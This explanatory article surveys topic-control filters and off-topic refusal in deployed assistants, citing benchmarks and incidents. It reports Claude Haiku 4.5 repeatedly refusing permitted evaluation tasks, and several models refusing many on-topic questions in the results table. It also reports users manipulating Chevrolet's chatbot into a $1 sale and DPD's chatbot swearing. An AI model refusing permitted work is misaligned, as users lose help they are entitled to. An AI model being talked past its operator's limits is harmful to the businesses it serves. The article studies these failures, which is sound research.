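Suppose the bank's assistant offers to explain either transfer fees or how to open a euro account, and the user replies, "Yes, the second one." The reply is on-topic, but it would be off-topic if the assistant's second offer had been to suggest some shares. A filter that receives only the system prompt and the latest message gives the reply the same score in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong at any threshold. Chua and colleagues leave conversations of several messages to future work.

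Nvidia sells a topic-control model that reads the whole conversation and works with NeMo Guardrails, its open library for adding checks to a language model. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model labels the user's latest message "on-topic" or "off-topic". The sample rules in Nvidia's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* bar a customer service assistant from discussing politics or other companies' products, but allow small talk. If the label is "off-topic", the user gets a stock refusal and the main model does not run.

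According to Nvidia's guide, topic control checks only user input, not the assistant's answers. If the bank's assistant strays into investment advice, the topic-control model first receives that advice when the user writes again, as part of the conversation history.

Bedrock's relevance score can have the same problem with short user replies, since "Yes, the second one" contains almost nothing to compare the answer with. The operator's software can mark earlier messages as part of the question, but only within Bedrock's length limit.

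### Invented distractions are too easy

Nvidia's training data shows a weakness of generated examples. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel, and then insert "distractors", messages meant to change the subject. In one example, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence just after the assistant has booked a flight.

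The team left banking out of the training data and used it for the test. Before training, Nvidia's 43-billion-parameter chatbot turned away only 23% of the distractors that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Afterwards it turned away 99% and answered slightly more of the on-topic messages.

The researchers then found that the generated distractors were off-topic but simplistic, so they asked two experts to write 100 harder ones. Every model did worse on these. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 82% on the generated distractors but only 72% on the experts', even when it was told to reason first. The trained models did only slightly worse and stayed well ahead.

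No one has published a comparable test of GovTech's filter. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the main test examples, so an F1 score of 99% may largely measure how well the classifier recognises the kind of off-topic requests GPT-4o writes. Real users make typing mistakes, leave out context and mix languages, while the experiments were mostly in English. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real requests after launch and retraining the filter on them.

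Topic data may also help guard models apply policies they were not trained on, where Roblox found that they often fail. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) added Nvidia's topic conversations to a guard model's training data. The model's average F1 rose from 86.2% to 90.9% on one test of custom policies, but only from 87.9% to 88.1% on another. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Nvidia has since used the same data to train Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a guard model that accepts an operator's own rules.

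### What models do without a filter

Some models keep to their task well with only a system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant could and couldn't do, with examples of good answers and refusals. The team asked every assistant 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects and 50 questions within its task. The table shows results in English.

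| Model | Off-topic questions not refused | On-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.1% | 0.1% |

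Mistral and GPT-4o mini rarely answered an off-topic question, but they also refused more than a quarter of the questions they were supposed to answer. The exam questions were very easy to recognise as off-topic. When the team reworded them to look like part of the assistant's task, GPT-5 refused 63% of them and Llama-3.3-70B only 4%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

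An assistant that fails to refuse one off-topic question can also become less likely to refuse later ones. Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain exam questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered a reworded question.

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each user message, telling the model to concentrate on its system prompt. This worked well for Llama-3.3-70B, which then refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions and 85% of the reworded ones, and still answered 98% of the on-topic ones. But the share of on-topic questions answered fell from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 67% to 19% for Mistral 24B in Hindi. The paper's conclusion that such reminders don't materially reduce helpfulness is therefore true only of some models. A second instruction, to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, usually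 prevented fewer on-topic answers than the reminder did, but also fewer off-topic ones.

The more reliably the main model refuses off-topic requests, the less an operator gains from a topic filter. If 5,000 of 100,000 requests are off-topic, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 950 legitimate requests, regardless of the main model. It prevents about 3,690 unwanted answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which would otherwise answer about 3,730 of the off-topic requests, and about 80 from GPT-5, which would otherwise answer about 80. The calculation assumes that the filter and the model make independent mistakes and that real requests are as easy to recognise as exam questions.

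A newer model can also be too strict about its role. *ScopeBench* (2026) asked 21 models to evaluate statements about cultural norms. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate 1,166 statements, 20.5% of one task, saying it was designed for coding and technical work, and it refused again when asked a second time. No other model avoided more than 0.9% of the questions. A test that only counted refusals would have scored Haiku's behavior as caution.

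### Chevrolet and DPD

In December 2023, people got the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, to write Python scripts, suggest a rival's Ford F-150 and agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. The dealer didn't honour the offer and took the chatbot down.

Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, said the chatbot had resisted many other attempts to make it misbehave and had disclosed no confidential data, according to Gizmodo. The company planned to use the logs to improve the chatbot. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian found that Fullpath's chatbots were refusing questions unrelated to cars.

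That restriction would stop the Python scripts but not the Ford recommendation or the $1 sale, which were both about buying a car. To catch those, the operator would need a rule against recommending competitors and a check on any price or promise in the answer.

In January 2024, parcel company DPD's chatbot swore while chatting with a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A toxicity filter could have caught the swearing, but probably not a politely worded poem about bad service.

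### Requests that topic filters handle badly

A filter that compares requests with a system prompt can't be more precise than the prompt. "You are a helpful assistant for our customers" excludes almost nothing, and Chua and colleagues accept that "off-topic" means little for an assistant that may chat about anything. The team also cut texts to about 1,000 tokens for the bi-encoder, so a rule at the end of a longer system prompt would have no effect.

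Mixed requests don't fit a yes-or-no label. A customer might ask the bank's assistant what a transfer costs and, in the same message, ask for a birthday greeting to send with the money. Blocking the message leaves the banking question unanswered, while passing it leaves the greeting to the main model. The operator could split the message and check each part, or let it through and instruct the main model to answer only the banking question.

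Some legitimate questions contain a forbidden word. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university assistant for questions about academic rules, warns that strict filters often refuse these questions without offering the user an alternative. That assistant instead takes the relevant keywords from a rejected question, searches for related material within its scope and suggests reworded questions that the user can click.

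Reworded questions wouldn't help in an emergency. Suppose a parent tells a toy shop's assistant, "My son swallowed the battery from the robot I bought." A strict filter may label this an off-topic medical question and reply that it can only help with orders. That label could be correct under GovTech's definition, so the refusal wouldn't count as a false positive.

An operator could run a separate check for emergencies before the topic filter and show the number of a poison centre or ambulance service. As with hotline numbers in ChatGPT, this check can have a low threshold. Raising the topic filter's threshold for all requests is a poor remedy, because it lets through many ordinary off-topic requests along with a few urgent ones.

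### Topic limits and helpfulness training

General helpfulness training rewards a model for answering harmless questions well, including questions a deployed assistant should decline, such as a physics problem put to a bank's assistant. Safety training doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore treat staying on topic as a separate skill that needs its own training examples.

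Their experiment supports this, since the trained chatbot declined nearly all the generated distractors without refusing on-topic messages more often. A simple reminder worked with Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that some models can recognise off-topic questions but answer them anyway.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) changes the activations of models that read images as well as text, aiming to let the operator choose which subjects the model declines. It measures wrong refusals as well as correct ones. Lei and colleagues tried a similar method on three text models and two assistants. Their combined score for answering on-topic questions and refusing others rose by 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for the best settings for each model and task.

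A model that learns to stay on topic can in principle still make exceptions, because it reads the whole message and writes its own reply. In the swallowed-battery case, general helpfulness training pushes the model towards the right response, telling the parent to get medical help immediately. An input filter that blocks the message prevents the model from giving that answer.
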